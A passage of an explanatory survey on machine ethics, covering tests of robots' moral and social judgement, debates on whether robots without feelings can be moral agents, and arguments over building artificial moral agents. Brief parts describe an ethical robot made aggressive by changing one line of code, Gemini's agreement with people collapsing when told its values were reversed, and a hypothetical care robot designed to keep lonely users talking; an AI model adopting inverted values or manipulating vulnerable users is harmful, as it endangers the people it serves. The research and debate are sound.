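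The researchers tested the robot in three living-room situations. When someone was watching television, the robot put off cleaning because of the noise. When the same person was looking at a phone, it started cleaning because it decided that this didn't require silence. When a dog was moving around nearby, the robot held off because the dog might get hurt and the noise might frighten it, although nobody had written a rule about frightening dogs.

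These decisions are sensible, but the researchers did not measure how often the robot got things right or ask residents what they would have preferred. Someone reading a difficult message on their phone might well want quiet. The researchers also avoided models that reason at length, because the delay would have been too long for a moving robot. The robot sent pictures of a living room to an outside company, which the researchers acknowledge is a privacy problem. They suggest running a model locally instead.

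Weiner and Korpan tested whether a model built for robots can judge how an interaction with people is going (*Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models*, October 2026). They used records of real conversations that people had at home with a storytelling robot. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 2 had to label each part of a conversation by whether the robot had made a social error, shown social skill or done neither.

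With only the transcript, the model was right 29.6% of the time, compared with 26% for the older, general-purpose GPT-4o-mini. Adding a still picture raised the model's score to 31.1%. All three scores were below the roughly 33% expected from picking one of the three labels at random. Both models tended to label conversation as socially skilled when the human judges had found it unremarkable.

On a second task, identifying more detailed social attributes such as how engaged the person was, the Gemini model scored 38.2% and GPT-4o-mini 41%. This time, adding a picture lowered the Gemini model's score to 34.2%. The differences between the two models are small, and Weiner and Korpan couldn't tell whether specialising in robotics caused them, since different companies made the models. The low scores matter more than these differences, because a robot that can't tell when it has just upset someone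 will struggle to judge whether a crying woman wants company.

### Acceptable answers and moral competence

Even a perfect score on these tests wouldn't show why a model had chosen its answers. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues distinguish *moral performance*, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from *moral competence*, the ability to produce them *based on morally relevant considerations*. Their definition of moral competence is narrower than Malle and Scheutz's, which covers a whole set of abilities.

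If the vacuum robot waits during a film because it has worked out that the noise would bother the viewer, that would be some evidence of competence. A robot that waits only because pictures of a lit television usually went with the answer "wait" in its training data would behave just as well during the film, but it would vacuum next to a sleeping baby in a room with no television.

A model may be reasoning about a moral question or only reproducing patterns from its training. Haas and colleagues call the difficulty of telling these two cases apart the *facsimile problem*. The robot's written explanation doesn't show which it is doing, because a model can reproduce explanations too. The moral Turing test has the same limitation, since a judge sees only what the machine did.

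They also point out that moral decisions depend on many considerations at once, including some that aren't moral, so a test that changes only one may miss how they interact. They add that people around the world disagree about morality, so researchers need a standard for models that companies deploy everywhere.

They propose a range of tests, some to expose imitation and others to confirm competence. Switching off the television while someone is asleep on the sofa, or changing the sofa's colour, should make no difference to the robot's decision, but sending everyone out of the room should. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) uses part of this idea by checking whether a model identifies the same moral features when irrelevant details change. The method doesn't need a second model to grade the answers, which is useful because that model's moral competence would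 also be in doubt. However, a model could pass by consistently overlooking the same moral feature.

Competence matters because nobody can test a robot in every home. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the researchers works, the researchers think proof of competence is probably the best evidence that a model will behave reliably on a large scale.

Most existing tests don't provide that evidence. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 evaluations from 2020 to 2025 and warn that such tests focus mainly on whether models match human judgements about carefully prepared scenarios. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) add that the scenarios often point out the morally important features, and that researchers rarely test whether a model recognises when it needs more information.

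RobotValues shares the first of these faults. The text with each picture explains why the robot's next move is uncertain, so the models never have to notice that there is a decision to make. Some of the hurried seminary students failed to do this. But RobotValues does test whether models can work out what a value requires in practice, which *Position* (2026) finds that most evaluations don't do. The ten models did badly on this test.

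Stronger models might do much better. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, and OpenAI has released much stronger models since. Han and colleagues also wanted to include Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, but cost and usage limits made running it on more than 8,000 images impractical. The closest evidence on newer models comes from Bhamidipaty and colleagues, who found that recent Claude models behaved well in written scenarios but much worse when they controlled a simulated robot.

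### Is a language model the comprehensive model?

A language model provides much of the comprehensive model that Wallach wanted, if "comprehensive" means covering many considerations or domains. GPT-4o took the dog's fear into account without special preparation, whereas a designer using LIDA would probably have had to add a detector for frightened animals. The same model could discuss a hospital ward or the site of a new airport.

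*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' answers to real-life dilemmas with people's. The models agreed with people when most people agreed with one another, but when people were divided, the models reflected less of the disagreement and relied on a narrower set of values. Prompting them to consider more values reduced the gap substantially, so they could evidently use the missing values but didn't by default.

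A bigger problem is that nobody designed the parts of a language model to represent distinct moral faculties, whereas LIDA's designers gave it separate modules. Training may have produced something that functions like empathy or habit, and a language model can describe how a crying woman might feel. But when a robot ignores her, an engineer has no empathy module to check for the fault. A language model therefore isn't a comprehensive model in Wallach's sense, because it doesn't explain how the different processes produce a judgement.

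Wallach argued that builders have to get the various processes to work together, and this is where the models seem weakest. The RobotValues models could often identify which value an action served but didn't choose accordingly. Llama took the number of lives into account when given a written description of a dilemma, but not when given a picture of the same dilemma. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) similarly argues that agents built on language models lack the prerequisites for coherent alignment, and that researchers should measure these prerequisites before deciding which values to give the agents.

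That supports Wallach's account of the problem more than his solution. Training on examples improved one model's choices, larger models were sometimes more consistent, and Abbo and colleagues got sensible behaviour from GPT-4o by listing in the prompt what it should consider. None of this required a theory of how people make moral decisions. An engineer also doesn't need to understand a robot's internal workings to check whether its abilities work together. The engineer can present the same dilemma in words, in a picture and in a real room, and see whether the robot makes the same choice each time.

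## Does a moral robot need feelings or consciousness?

Even if a robot chose well in all of these tests, whether they used words, pictures or real rooms, many philosophers would say that it was only imitating moral judgement, because it experiences nothing.

This objection is easiest to assess with a robot that behaves well. Ruth's husband died a week ago, and she tells her care robot that she should have called the ambulance sooner. The robot stops clearing the table. It asks about that night, listens, reminds her that a doctor had found nothing wrong the day before, and offers to phone her daughter. It doesn't try to cheer her up, and because she isn't religious, it doesn't tell her that her husband is in a better place. A kind friend might do the same, but the robot feels nothing at any point.

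Critics draw three different conclusions about robots that lack feelings or consciousness. Some expect such a robot to decide badly sooner or later. Some say it isn't a moral agent, however well it decides. Others say nobody can properly blame it if it does wrong. A person can accept one of these conclusions and reject another. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, for example, think that a being needs intentionality and some kind of free will before people can hold it responsible, but that a machine can do the right thing and justify it without either.

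### The Chinese room

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument that computers don't understand anything. Don Howard explains it in Big Questions Online's *Can Machines Become Moral?* In Searle's thought experiment, you know no Chinese and are alone in a locked room with a vast set of rule books in your own language. People send in questions in Chinese, and you follow the rules to produce answers so good that Chinese speakers think you understand the questions. You don't, and Searle thinks a computer doesn't understand anything either, because it also only follows rules.

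If Searle is right, Ruth's robot can say the right words without knowing what death is. In that case, if moral agents have to understand what they are doing, the robot is not one. But Searle's argument is no reason to expect bad decisions from the robot, because he assumes that the answers from the Chinese room are perfect.

Howard replies that people don't understand consciousness even in themselves, so they can't be sure it is more than the competence such a machine has. He also objects that Searle's example depends on explicit rules, while neural networks work differently. This objection seems weak, since a person in the room could work through a network's arithmetic by hand without learning any Chinese. Searle's own claim was narrower than people often suppose. He rejected the idea that running the right program is enough for thought, but the thesis *Artificial Moral Agency* quotes his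 remark that a machine can obviously think, because "we are precisely such machines".

Another reply spells out what moral understanding involves. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) uses a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of it, explain it in their own words, and draw the right conclusion about a similar case. Ruth's robot might explain why "at least he had a long life" would hurt her, and work out that the same words could comfort a neighbour who often says them herself. None of these abilities obviously requires conscious experience, and testing a robot on new cases would show whether it had only memorised condolences. Searle could answer that the person in the room might produce all these explanations too, but then he could no longer point to anything the robot is unable to do.

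### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made two arguments against autonomous weapons that would also apply to a care robot. John Danaher sets out the first in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015):

1. A robot can exercise moral judgement only if programmers can reduce moral judgement to an exhaustive list of principles.
2. Nobody can do this.
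3. Therefore, a robot can't exercise moral judgement.

The second premise comes from philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued that any moral code, however subtle, would seem wrong in some cases if applied mechanically. For example, a rule against criticising the dead sounds sensible, but it seems wrong to apply it when Ruth wants to laugh about her late husband's terrible driving. So this argument does imply that a robot following a fixed code would make some bad decisions. Danaher replies that machine learning lets a system infer its own principles from examples, so nobody has to list them. That reply looks stronger now than it did in 2015, because language models can handle many moral situations that no programmer described.

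The second argument is that a robot's decisions might match or surpass human ones and still not be "made for the right reasons", a claim by Purves and his colleagues that Behdadi and Munthe (2020) quote in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*. In Danaher's illustration, a human soldier with sound moral judgement picks the wrong target 20% of the time, while a machine that can't use moral reasons does so 5% of the time. Purves and his colleagues think there is still something wrong with using the machine, much as there would be with sending a sociopath who happened to obey the laws of war. They accept that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh this.

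*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) replies that soldiers sometimes act for wrong reasons, so a machine that can't do so may be preferable. Similarly, a human carer might comfort Ruth in the hope of an inheritance, whereas the robot has no such hope. But its manufacturer might have designed it to keep lonely customers talking so that they renew their subscriptions, in which case Ruth would still be subject to the manufacturer's bad motive.

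Semler holds that the robot can act for moral reasons. On this view, an agent helps for a moral reason if it believes that helping is right, wants to do what is right, and helps because of both. Most theories define beliefs and desires by what they do in the mind, and people rarely feel anything in particular when they believe that Switzerland is a country. The agent must also notice what is morally relevant, count it for or against an action, and act differently when the reasons change. The robot would meet this standard if Ruth asked for some time alone and it left because it took her wish as a reason to go.

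### Feeling what is at stake

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, would say that Ruth's wish was never a reason for the robot. In a similar example, a robot sees somebody struggling with heavy groceries and offers to carry them. The person's difficulty matters to a human helper, who knows how aching arms feel, but for the robot it only triggers an instruction. The argument has four premises:

1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
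2. Only a being that values things can do that.
3. Only a being that feels can value anything.
4. Robots don't feel.

It follows that robots aren't moral agents. The third premise is the controversial one, and Véliz supports it with David Hume's view that beliefs alone don't move anyone to act morally. Her argument would remove a level from Moor's scale, because nothing could be an explicit ethical agent without the consciousness of a full one. But Formosa and Ryan treat an explicit agent that can handle every kind of moral situation as functionally equivalent to a full one.

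Wallach and colleagues describe Steve Torrance's "organic view", which holds that only living organisms can be sentient and that morality grew out of the biological history of our species. On this view, an artificial humanoid would probably lack the "empathic rationality" that moral agents need. Véliz is less definite about biology, but thinks a machine would probably need a body like ours before anyone had reason to suspect that it felt anything.

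Véliz also expects robots without feelings to make mistakes, because they follow proxies for what matters. A programmer who wanted a robot to avoid causing suffering might tell it not to make people cry, but vaccinations make children cry. A robot with this rule would try to stop Ruth's tears, even though she might need to cry. The programmer could add exceptions, but there would always be another case. This is a fair warning about simple rules, though it's less clear that it applies to a robot with a language model trained on a great deal of writing about why mourners cry.

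Semler separates *cognitive empathy*, which is representing what someone feels, from *affective empathy*, which is sharing the feeling. Ruth's robot has only the first. Some philosophers think psychopaths show that cognitive empathy isn't enough, since psychopaths seem to know what others feel without sharing it, and often treat people badly. Semler answers that psychopaths also have trouble governing their behaviour rationally, which could explain their conduct. They may also be moral agents who simply behave badly.

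People's moral understanding also goes well beyond their own experience. Having been sad doesn't make someone understand depression, and we can see why it's wrong to hurt an octopus without any idea what it's like to be one. Véliz agrees that nobody needs to have felt every kind of pain, but thinks a moral agent needs some sense of pleasure and pain. Semler admits that there is no known example of moral understanding without any experience, so the view that experience isn't necessary is partly speculative. But he asks why having felt a little pain should make the difference. Véliz might answer that a being that had never felt anything could learn that people avoid pain, but not what makes it worth avoiding.

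Even if Semler is right, the robot may not be able to comfort Ruth as a person could. Véliz observes that people in difficulty can take special comfort from others who have been through something similar. Ruth might want somebody to be sad with her, and it would be false for the robot to say "I know how you feel". This limits the comfort it can give, but it could openly say that it doesn't feel grief and still make good decisions about how to help.

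### Choosing its own goals

Engineers usually call a machine autonomous if it works without direct human control. For Kant, autonomy meant that a moral agent can recognise what morality demands without an outside authority, and act accordingly. Robots get their goals from designers, so on this account they aren't moral agents. Véliz gives the example of a killer robot that can't become a pacifist after thinking about what it does. Ruth's robot likewise can't conclude that comforting people is a waste of its time.

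One reply is that people don't choose their starting points either. Thomas Powers, quoted by Behdadi and Munthe, compares a child's genes to software and hardware, and its upbringing to instructions from outside. A test that excluded everything whose goals came from outside would exclude human beings. The Kantian can answer that adults can question what their parents taught them. But then the argument is about whether the agent can revise its goals, rather than where they came from.

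Véliz wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons. This is less obviously true of language models, which often change their answers when a user argues with them, though a critic could say the argument is only another input. Ruth's family might not want a robot with full Kantian autonomy anyway, because if it could reject any of its goals after reflection, it could also reject the goal of being kind to her.

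### Nothing to give up

The computer scientist Drew McDermott made a different objection, which Wallach and colleagues mention in their 2010 paper on LIDA. He claimed that moral decisions essentially involve a tension between self-interest and the needs of others, which would be extremely difficult to build into a computer. Unlike a friend who gives up an evening to sit with Ruth, the robot sacrifices nothing. If McDermott is right, its kindness doesn't come from a moral decision. But this is no reason to expect it to treat Ruth badly, and she might even be safer with a carer that has no interests of its own to put ahead of hers.

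An engineer could give the robot competing goals, for example through feelings like LIDA's, so that it weighed its low battery against staying with Ruth. McDermott's supporters would probably reply that a flat battery doesn't matter *to the robot*, which brings back the argument about feeling.

In their 2011 paper, Wallach and colleagues avoid the problem by defining a moral choice as any choice influenced by consideration for its effects on others, whether or not the agent has to overcome a selfish desire. This definition seems closer to ordinary usage, since a nurse who loves her work and never thinks of neglecting a patient still makes moral decisions. McDermott's point may matter more for understanding other people. Ruth might feel guilty because she is partly relieved that months of caring for her husband are over, and a robot that couldn't represent such a conflict might respond clumsily.

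### Blaming the robot

If the robot had instead bluntly told Ruth that an earlier call would have saved her husband, she might have been furious with it. But Robert Sparrow and others argue that blame and punishment make sense only for a being that can feel them, for example through shame or remorse. Similarly, Véliz argues that losing freedom in prison is a punishment only for someone who values freedom. This argument supports only the conclusion that people can't properly blame the robot. It doesn't settle how well the robot decides or who should answer for the harm instead.

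The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* points out that robots will sometimes make mistakes, and argues that useful ones should be able to interpret human blame and respond appropriately. Ruth's robot could recognise her anger, apologise and avoid such remarks in future. That would serve one purpose of blame, changing behaviour, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks wrongdoers deserve to feel bad about what they have done.

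Semler imagines a being without conscious experience that has harmed someone, can explain why this was wrong, and offers compensation. Semler sees no good reason to deny that this being is responsible, though praising it to make it happy would be out of place.

### Consciousness as a job

Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "consciousness". *Phenomenal consciousness* is what an experience feels like, such as the pain of a burn. *Access consciousness* means that information is available to memory, reasoning and other mental processes. Semler thinks moral agents need only access consciousness.

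Wallach and colleagues also focus on what consciousness does. An agent in a complicated situation has to recognise that something morally significant is happening, pick out the essential facts and judge what other people intend, all in time to act. When Ruth mentions the ambulance, the robot has to connect her remark with the death, her guilt, the doctor's visit and her daughter. In LIDA, the broadcast from the global workspace performs this function, which a machine could carry out whether or not it felt anything.

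In support, Wallach suggests that consciousness evolved partly because sustained attention helped animals evaluate unclear information, and that moral decision-making evolved along with it. For example, an animal sees a predator in the distance, but the sight triggers neither fight nor flight. The animal keeps watching and may realise that the predator has just eaten, so it returns to feeding its young and looks up now and then. This hypothesis is speculative, and the animal's choice is moral only in a very minimal sense. The hypothesis also explains why attention is useful but does not show that the feeling of being conscious contributed anything.

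The three concede that some moral challenges may require phenomenal experience, which their model might not capture. They say that if Torrance is right, silicon agents will never get beyond "a kind of deductive empathy", which is roughly what Ruth's robot has. They add that if real empathy depends on feeling, as Torrance holds, an agent's sensitivity to other people's feelings might count as evidence that it feels something itself. A robot that kept comforting Ruth well would then give us some reason to doubt that it felt nothing. The evidence would be weak, though, because a language model can learn what to say to the bereaved from people who did feel grief.

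### Moral agents without minds

In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders defended what they called a "mind-less morality", which avoids the question of inner experience. As Behdadi and Munthe summarise it, an agent must interact with its environment, be able to change its own state without an immediate outside cause, and adapt how it does so in response to results. Floridi and Sanders argue that nobody can directly inspect another being's mental states, so we already have to identify moral agents by what we can observe.

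Ruth's robot easily meets these conditions, but a vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room might meet them too. Floridi and Sanders can accept this because they don't think such agents deserve blame. They think an artificial agent can be a source of good or evil, and that people can respond to a bad one by modifying it. Véliz objects that calling something a moral agent already means treating it as responsible for what it does.

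We don't have to redefine moral agency just because we can't inspect other minds. The philosopher Linda Johansson proposes treating a machine *as if* it had the relevant mental states when it shows the usual outward signs of them. Ruth's family could treat a machine this way and still believe that a true moral agent must have feelings.

Behdadi and Munthe think this debate has become too confused to be useful in practice. They propose asking how far machines should take part in activities where we normally assume the participants are moral agents. For Ruth, that means asking whether a robot should be the one to sit with her, whether it may phone her daughter without permission, and what happens if her friends visit less because the robot is there. People already adjust such roles for one another, for example by giving children more responsibility as they grow up.

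Véliz finds this unsatisfying, because people have practical reasons for asking whether machines are moral agents, above all to ensure that somebody takes responsibility for what the machines do. But Behdadi and Munthe can include responsibility among the questions to settle about a role. Their approach has another difficulty, which they call the *demarcation problem*. A standard that keeps robots out of a role may also exclude some people who belong in it. For example, a rule that only those who share others' feelings may comfort the bereaved would exclude a kind but emotionally detached nurse.

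### What evidence could settle

Researchers could test whether robots without feelings decide badly. They could give robots and experienced carers the same unfamiliar situations involving grief, and ask bereaved people to judge the responses without knowing which were which. If the robots kept making mistakes that the carers avoided, Véliz's prediction would be more plausible, although the cause might be poor perception or training. Researchers could also test whether people like Ruth still feel comforted once they know the robot feels nothing.

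Whether a particular robot is conscious is harder to settle. Howard regards what machines can do as an empirical question. He recalls Auguste Comte's claim in the 1830s that science could never discover the chemical composition of the stars, which scientists soon did by analysing starlight. But there is no agreed instrument for detecting experience, so evidence about a robot's behaviour or internal workings will persuade only those who already accept a theory of consciousness.

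Other disagreements are about what "moral" means, so they would remain even if everyone had all the facts. Semler and Véliz could agree on everything that Ruth's robot represents and does, and that it feels nothing, yet still disagree about whether it acted for a moral reason. McDermott and Wallach could agree that the robot had no selfish desire to overcome and still dispute whether it made a moral decision.

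The choice between meanings of "moral agent" isn't arbitrary, because people can argue that one is more useful or fits our other beliefs better. Véliz worries that if people call algorithms moral agents, the companies that make them will escape blame. That is a reason to use the term carefully, but it doesn't show that moral agency requires feeling. A company can be responsible for what its robot does even if the robot is responsible too.

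## Should robots be given moral decisions at all?

Even if a robot could count as a moral agent, people would still have to decide whether to let it make moral decisions. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) make a much-discussed case against doing so in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. They ask why anyone should want an artificial moral agent (AMA), meaning a machine that reasons about moral considerations and isn't merely safe, and leave aside whether engineers can build one. They reject seven reasons that machine ethicists have given for building AMAs, and they think the burden of proof is on those who want to build them.

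Two sets of replies followed. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects answers from eight machine ethicists and commentators, who wrote most of them separately and often disagreed with one another. Formosa and Ryan later examined all seven reasons and concluded that some robots, but by no means all, should make moral decisions.

### The cat on the vacuum cleaner

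One argument for building artificial moral agents (AMAs) is that they are inevitable. Wallach expected robots with moral decision-making abilities to become a technological necessity. How plausible this is depends partly on how often robots will face moral situations. Scheutz argues in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures* that any ordinary situation can become morally charged. For example, a cat jumps on a stopped robot vacuum cleaner. When the robot starts moving, the frightened cat leaps off and sprains its ankle. The robot has safety features, but its designers didn't anticipate the cat, and it can't learn from an injury it doesn't detect.

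In a harder example, a care robot has to consult a remote supervisor before it gives any medication. Its patient wakes in terrible pain and asks for a painkiller, which the robot knows would be harmless. The wireless connection is down, so the robot must either break the rule or leave the patient in pain.

Scheutz doubts that an engineer could fix such problems with a few extra rules. Suppose the engineer programs the robot to avoid a list of forbidden actions. The robot may then do nothing, which can also be wrong, so the engineer forbids inaction as well. Now every option is forbidden, and the care robot needs a way to choose the least bad one. An ordinary cost-benefit score might not help, because the energy needed to carry a badly injured person to hospital could count as a reason to wait for help. Scheutz concludes that robots need to represent norms and values explicitly and reason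 about them. He considers a ban on autonomous robots unrealistic.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that requiring moral reasoning of any machine that could cause harm would turn almost everything, even a kettle, into a moral agent. Industrial robots have injured and even killed people, and a fridge connected to the internet could leak personal data that somebody then uses for blackmail.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's central distinction is between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. A therapy dog in a home for elderly people works with vulnerable residents and could hurt one of them. Its trainers make sure it is safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system, listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack in the caller's speech and breathing. Somebody's life may depend on its warning, but a human operator decides what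 to do. They accept that robots will work in hospitals and on battlefields, but deny that people must therefore hand over the moral decisions there.

This correction is useful, but Corti may be the wrong example. Fabio Fossa, writing in Poulsen and colleagues, points out that Corti only supports a person who is doing the job. If a company automated the entire emergency line, the machine would decide who got an ambulance, and that task would give it a moral role even if nobody had meant it to have one. Formosa and Ryan make a similar point about driverless cars, which may have to choose between two collisions before a person could take over.

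Alan Winfield, who helped build the Bristol rescue robot, agrees with van Wynsberghe and Robbins that artificial moral agents (AMAs) are not inevitable. The Andersons claim only that the *need* for machine ethics is inevitable, because engineers are already developing machines that act on their own in ethically significant ways. Only a conditional claim holds up: if people fully automate a job that involves moral choices, the machine's behaviour will settle those choices, whether or not anyone designed it to take them into account.

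### Would a safe machine be enough?

Many machine ethicists want artificial moral agents (AMAs) because they think AMAs would prevent harm. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that engineers already know how to prevent harm without them. A lawnmower has a guard over its blades, a lift door has a sensor, and people don't use chainsaws in nurseries. They cite the robot ethicist Amanda Sharkey, who objects to calling machines "ethical" and wants engineers to build safe ones instead. They also quote Noel Sharkey, who calls the word "moral" a "linguistic 'trojan horse'" because it brings in human concepts that don't apply to a computer. A customer who hears that a robot is moral may believe it cares about her, and the manufacturer can profit from her mistake.

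Formosa and Ryan describe three kinds of case in which safety isn't enough:

- **Harm through inaction.** A safe robot won't knock you into a river, but it won't pull you out either.
- **One person's safety against another's.** A robotic triage nurse may have too little medicine for everyone who needs it.
- **Safety against another value.** A patient may refuse medicine that would help.

They add that these cases call for an AMA only when handing the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate.

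The rescue case is the least convincing, because an engineer could treat rescuing people as one more safety function. Critics of the Bristol experiments said that a more capable robot would have saved more lives than a more ethical one. Winfield answers that stopping a child from walking into a hole is a moral act as well as a safe one because of the intention behind it, which belongs to the robot's designers and not the robot. But the designer of a lawnmower guard also has good intentions, so this answer seems to concede much of the critics' point.

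Conflicts between safety and other values are harder to dismiss. Fossa imagines a seriously ill woman of sound mind who decides to stop eating. Her care robot keeps feeding her without injuring her. The robot is safe, but many people would say it is wronging her. In the Andersons' opposite example, a robot looking after a small child pushes him over to keep him from running in front of a speeding car. The best action causes some harm, and a simple rule against hurting people would forbid it.

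Adam Poulsen, who designs care robots, wants both kinds of protection. His autonomous wheelchair would let an impatient user steer, out of respect for her independence, but because safety always comes first, it would take back control if she were about to hit something. This priority is sensible for a wheelchair, but a feeding robot that followed it strictly would keep feeding the woman in Fossa's example.

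### Boxes for unpredictable machines

Another argument for AMAs is that engineers can't predict everything a sophisticated robot will do, so the robot needs some moral ability to govern its own behaviour. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would rather restrict where people use it. For example, nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, but this is harmless because it only plays Go.

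Robbins later called this approach "envelopment". A dishwasher encloses the plates and water in a box, so it can't accidentally hit anyone, as a humanoid dishwashing robot might. For driverless cars, the enclosure would be a zone with signs and markings that the cars could read in any weather, and with no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers.

Formosa and Ryan reply that such zones would leave everyone outside them exposed to human drivers, who may be more dangerous. A car could also break down inside a zone, or an animal could get in. Envelopment works well for washing dishes, but it has much greater drawbacks when a machine is useful because it can go where people go.

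In the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, the philosopher Alejandro Rosas adds that AlphaGo is harmless because its knowledge is limited to Go. A robot that could learn about any subject would also learn how people get hurt, and Rosas thinks it would be unwise to build one without also teaching it that harm is bad. In 2019 this was a worry about the distant future, but language models with very broad knowledge now direct some robots.

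The argument from complexity is also hard to reconcile with the claim that AMAs would earn public trust. As van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out, machine ethicists can't easily promise a machine that is both unpredictable and trustworthy. Formosa and Ryan partly agree, since a bomb that always explodes is more predictable than a weapon that doesn't fire when it detects a child. They conclude that trust doesn't count for or against AMAs in general. Winfield is sceptical too, so public trust has little support as a reason for building AMAs, even among the people who replied.

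### A fourth glass of wine

In the 2012 film *Robot & Frank*, a retired burglar persuades his robot to help him steal again. A robot with moral judgement could refuse, and some machine ethicists cite preventing misuse as another reason to build artificial moral agents. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that it's often unclear what counts as misuse, and that a robot which refuses requests limits people's freedom. They describe a woman who has had a few drinks and needs to escape from a violent partner, but whose car won't start because its breathalyser detects too much alcohol. Their other example is an elderly person at home who asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine.

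Formosa and Ryan think the car story supports their side, because an ordinary breathalyser lock can't take the woman's danger into account. But a car that made exceptions would have to tell a real emergency from a drunk driver's lie. Poulsen says he would never turn a breathalyser into an artificial moral agent (AMA), because its whole purpose is to keep everyone safe.

Defenders of artificial moral agents (AMAs) gave different answers about whether the robot should fetch the wine. Formosa and Ryan would usually have the robot fetch it, as a relative would, because people are entitled to make unhealthy choices. The Andersons would have it contact the doctor instead if the doctor had asked to be told about heavy drinking. Poulsen puts well-being above pleasure.

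Erica Neely, another contributor to Poulsen and colleagues, thinks the answer depends on what the robot is for. If it is just a physical aid, like a grabber for high shelves, it should bring the wine and needs no moral reasoning. If the person has agreed to let it look after their health, it should probably refuse, though perhaps not when the person is dying and the aim is comfort. Neely also thinks preventing misuse is a bad reason to build AMAs, since we don't try to make all objects light just because somebody could drop a heavy one on a passer-by.

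Some of these disagreements would disappear if everyone knew about the person's health and what the person had asked the robot to do. Still, people who want to give robots moral judgement disagree about a case as minor as a glass of wine, which is a little awkward for their position.

A moral robot also creates new opportunities for misuse. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) report three experiments in which they modified an ethical robot and found it very easy to make it competitive or even aggressive. A robot that protects someone has to predict what would be bad for them, and it can use the same prediction to hurt them. The Bristol robot, for example, follows a rule to pick the action that is least dangerous for the human. If somebody changed "least" to "most", the robot would let the human fall into the hole. Winfield later said that changing less than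 one line of code was enough to make an ethical robot competitive or aggressive.

The ethics of Winfield's robot took up only a few lines of code, which made them easy to attack. A language model's values aren't written down in one place, but an attacker may not need to find them. When Sermanet and colleagues told Gemini that its sense of good and bad was reversed, its agreement with people fell sharply. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering can't prevent misuse without laws and institutions to govern how people use robots. They still favour ethical robots, but warn that without this governance such robots could make misuse more likely.

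### Better than us?

Gips suggested that a robot could live as a moral saint, which very few people manage. The philosopher Eric Dietrich went further and proposed that humans should leave the planet to machines that would behave better. Robots wouldn't get tired, and they needn't favour their own relatives.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask how anyone would know that a machine's moral judgement was better, since philosophers don't agree on a standard. They also worry that if machines made our moral decisions, we might lose the ability to make them, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls *moral deskilling*. On Aristotle's view, people become good by practising, and practising is itself part of a good life.

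Formosa and Ryan answer the first objection with the example of a driver who suddenly has to choose between hitting a tree, which would kill her, and hitting a child. She has no time to think, so she will act on instinct. A self-driving car might have time to consider what matters morally, and they think this makes its decision better whatever the ultimate truth about morality. But a car could consider the right things and weigh them badly, so the example shows only that its way of deciding might be better.

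Their answer on deskilling is stronger. One robot in a laboratory won't damage anybody's moral skills, and even if AMAs became common, people would still use those skills with family and friends and in elections. Formosa and Ryan also think it would be perverse to reject better decisions just to keep practising on worse ones. Poulsen recalls that Socrates thought writing would make people forgetful. That comparison is less reassuring than Poulsen intends, since few people now learn long poems by heart. Care work may deserve particular caution, as Formosa and Ryan accept, because many people practise patience and sympathy in it.

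Winfield calls the idea that robots can resolve ethical dilemmas better than humans a fallacy. His robot had trouble deciding which of two others to save.

The last of the seven reasons is that building AMAs teaches us about morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that people's moral thinking depends on emotion, evolution and irrelevant details of the situation, so a program based on an ethical theory reveals little about it. Formosa and Ryan point to the principle that the Andersons' medical program learned from experts. That result is real but modest, and researchers can learn such things without selling a robot or letting one make decisions about patients. Winfield takes roughly this position, valuing the research but doubting that AMAs belong in the real world.

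### Whose ethics?

According to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, Ryan Tonkens argued that there is no point in trying to program an ethical theory into a machine because people will never agree on which one to use. Formosa and Ryan answer that people agree about plenty of things, such as that killing for fun is wrong. People also broadly agree on the rules of war and some principles of medical ethics, and they make moral decisions every day without waiting for philosophers to settle their disputes. Rosas suggests human rights as a minimum that every artificial moral agent should respect.

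This seems right about ordinary cases, but it doesn't help much with contested ones, which defenders handle in different ways. The Andersons wouldn't let a machine act on its own in any area where there is no consensus about what it should do. Applied strictly, their rule might keep driverless cars off the road, because people disagree about whom a car should hit when it can't avoid a collision. Rosas would have the law decide such cases and have the car programmed to obey it, so the car wouldn't need to reason about ethics. Formosa and Ryan treat who should choose a machine's ethical settings (users, manufacturers or regulators) as a question about how to build artificial moral agents, not whether to build them.

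That separation is a bit too simple. A driver's questionable choice affects the people in one accident, but every car with the same software may repeat a manufacturer's questionable choice. Disagreement therefore matters more for machines than for individual people, even if it isn't a reason to give up on the machines.

### Who answers for the harm?

According to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, Johnson and Miller want engineers to design technology so that responsibility stays "tethered to humans". The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that people own robots and are responsible for what the robots can do, so designers should avoid making them moral agents.

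Formosa and Ryan identify three worries about responsibility. People may blame a robot when they should blame its manufacturer. There may be nobody fully responsible, because the machine made some of the decisions. And nobody knows how to punish a robot.

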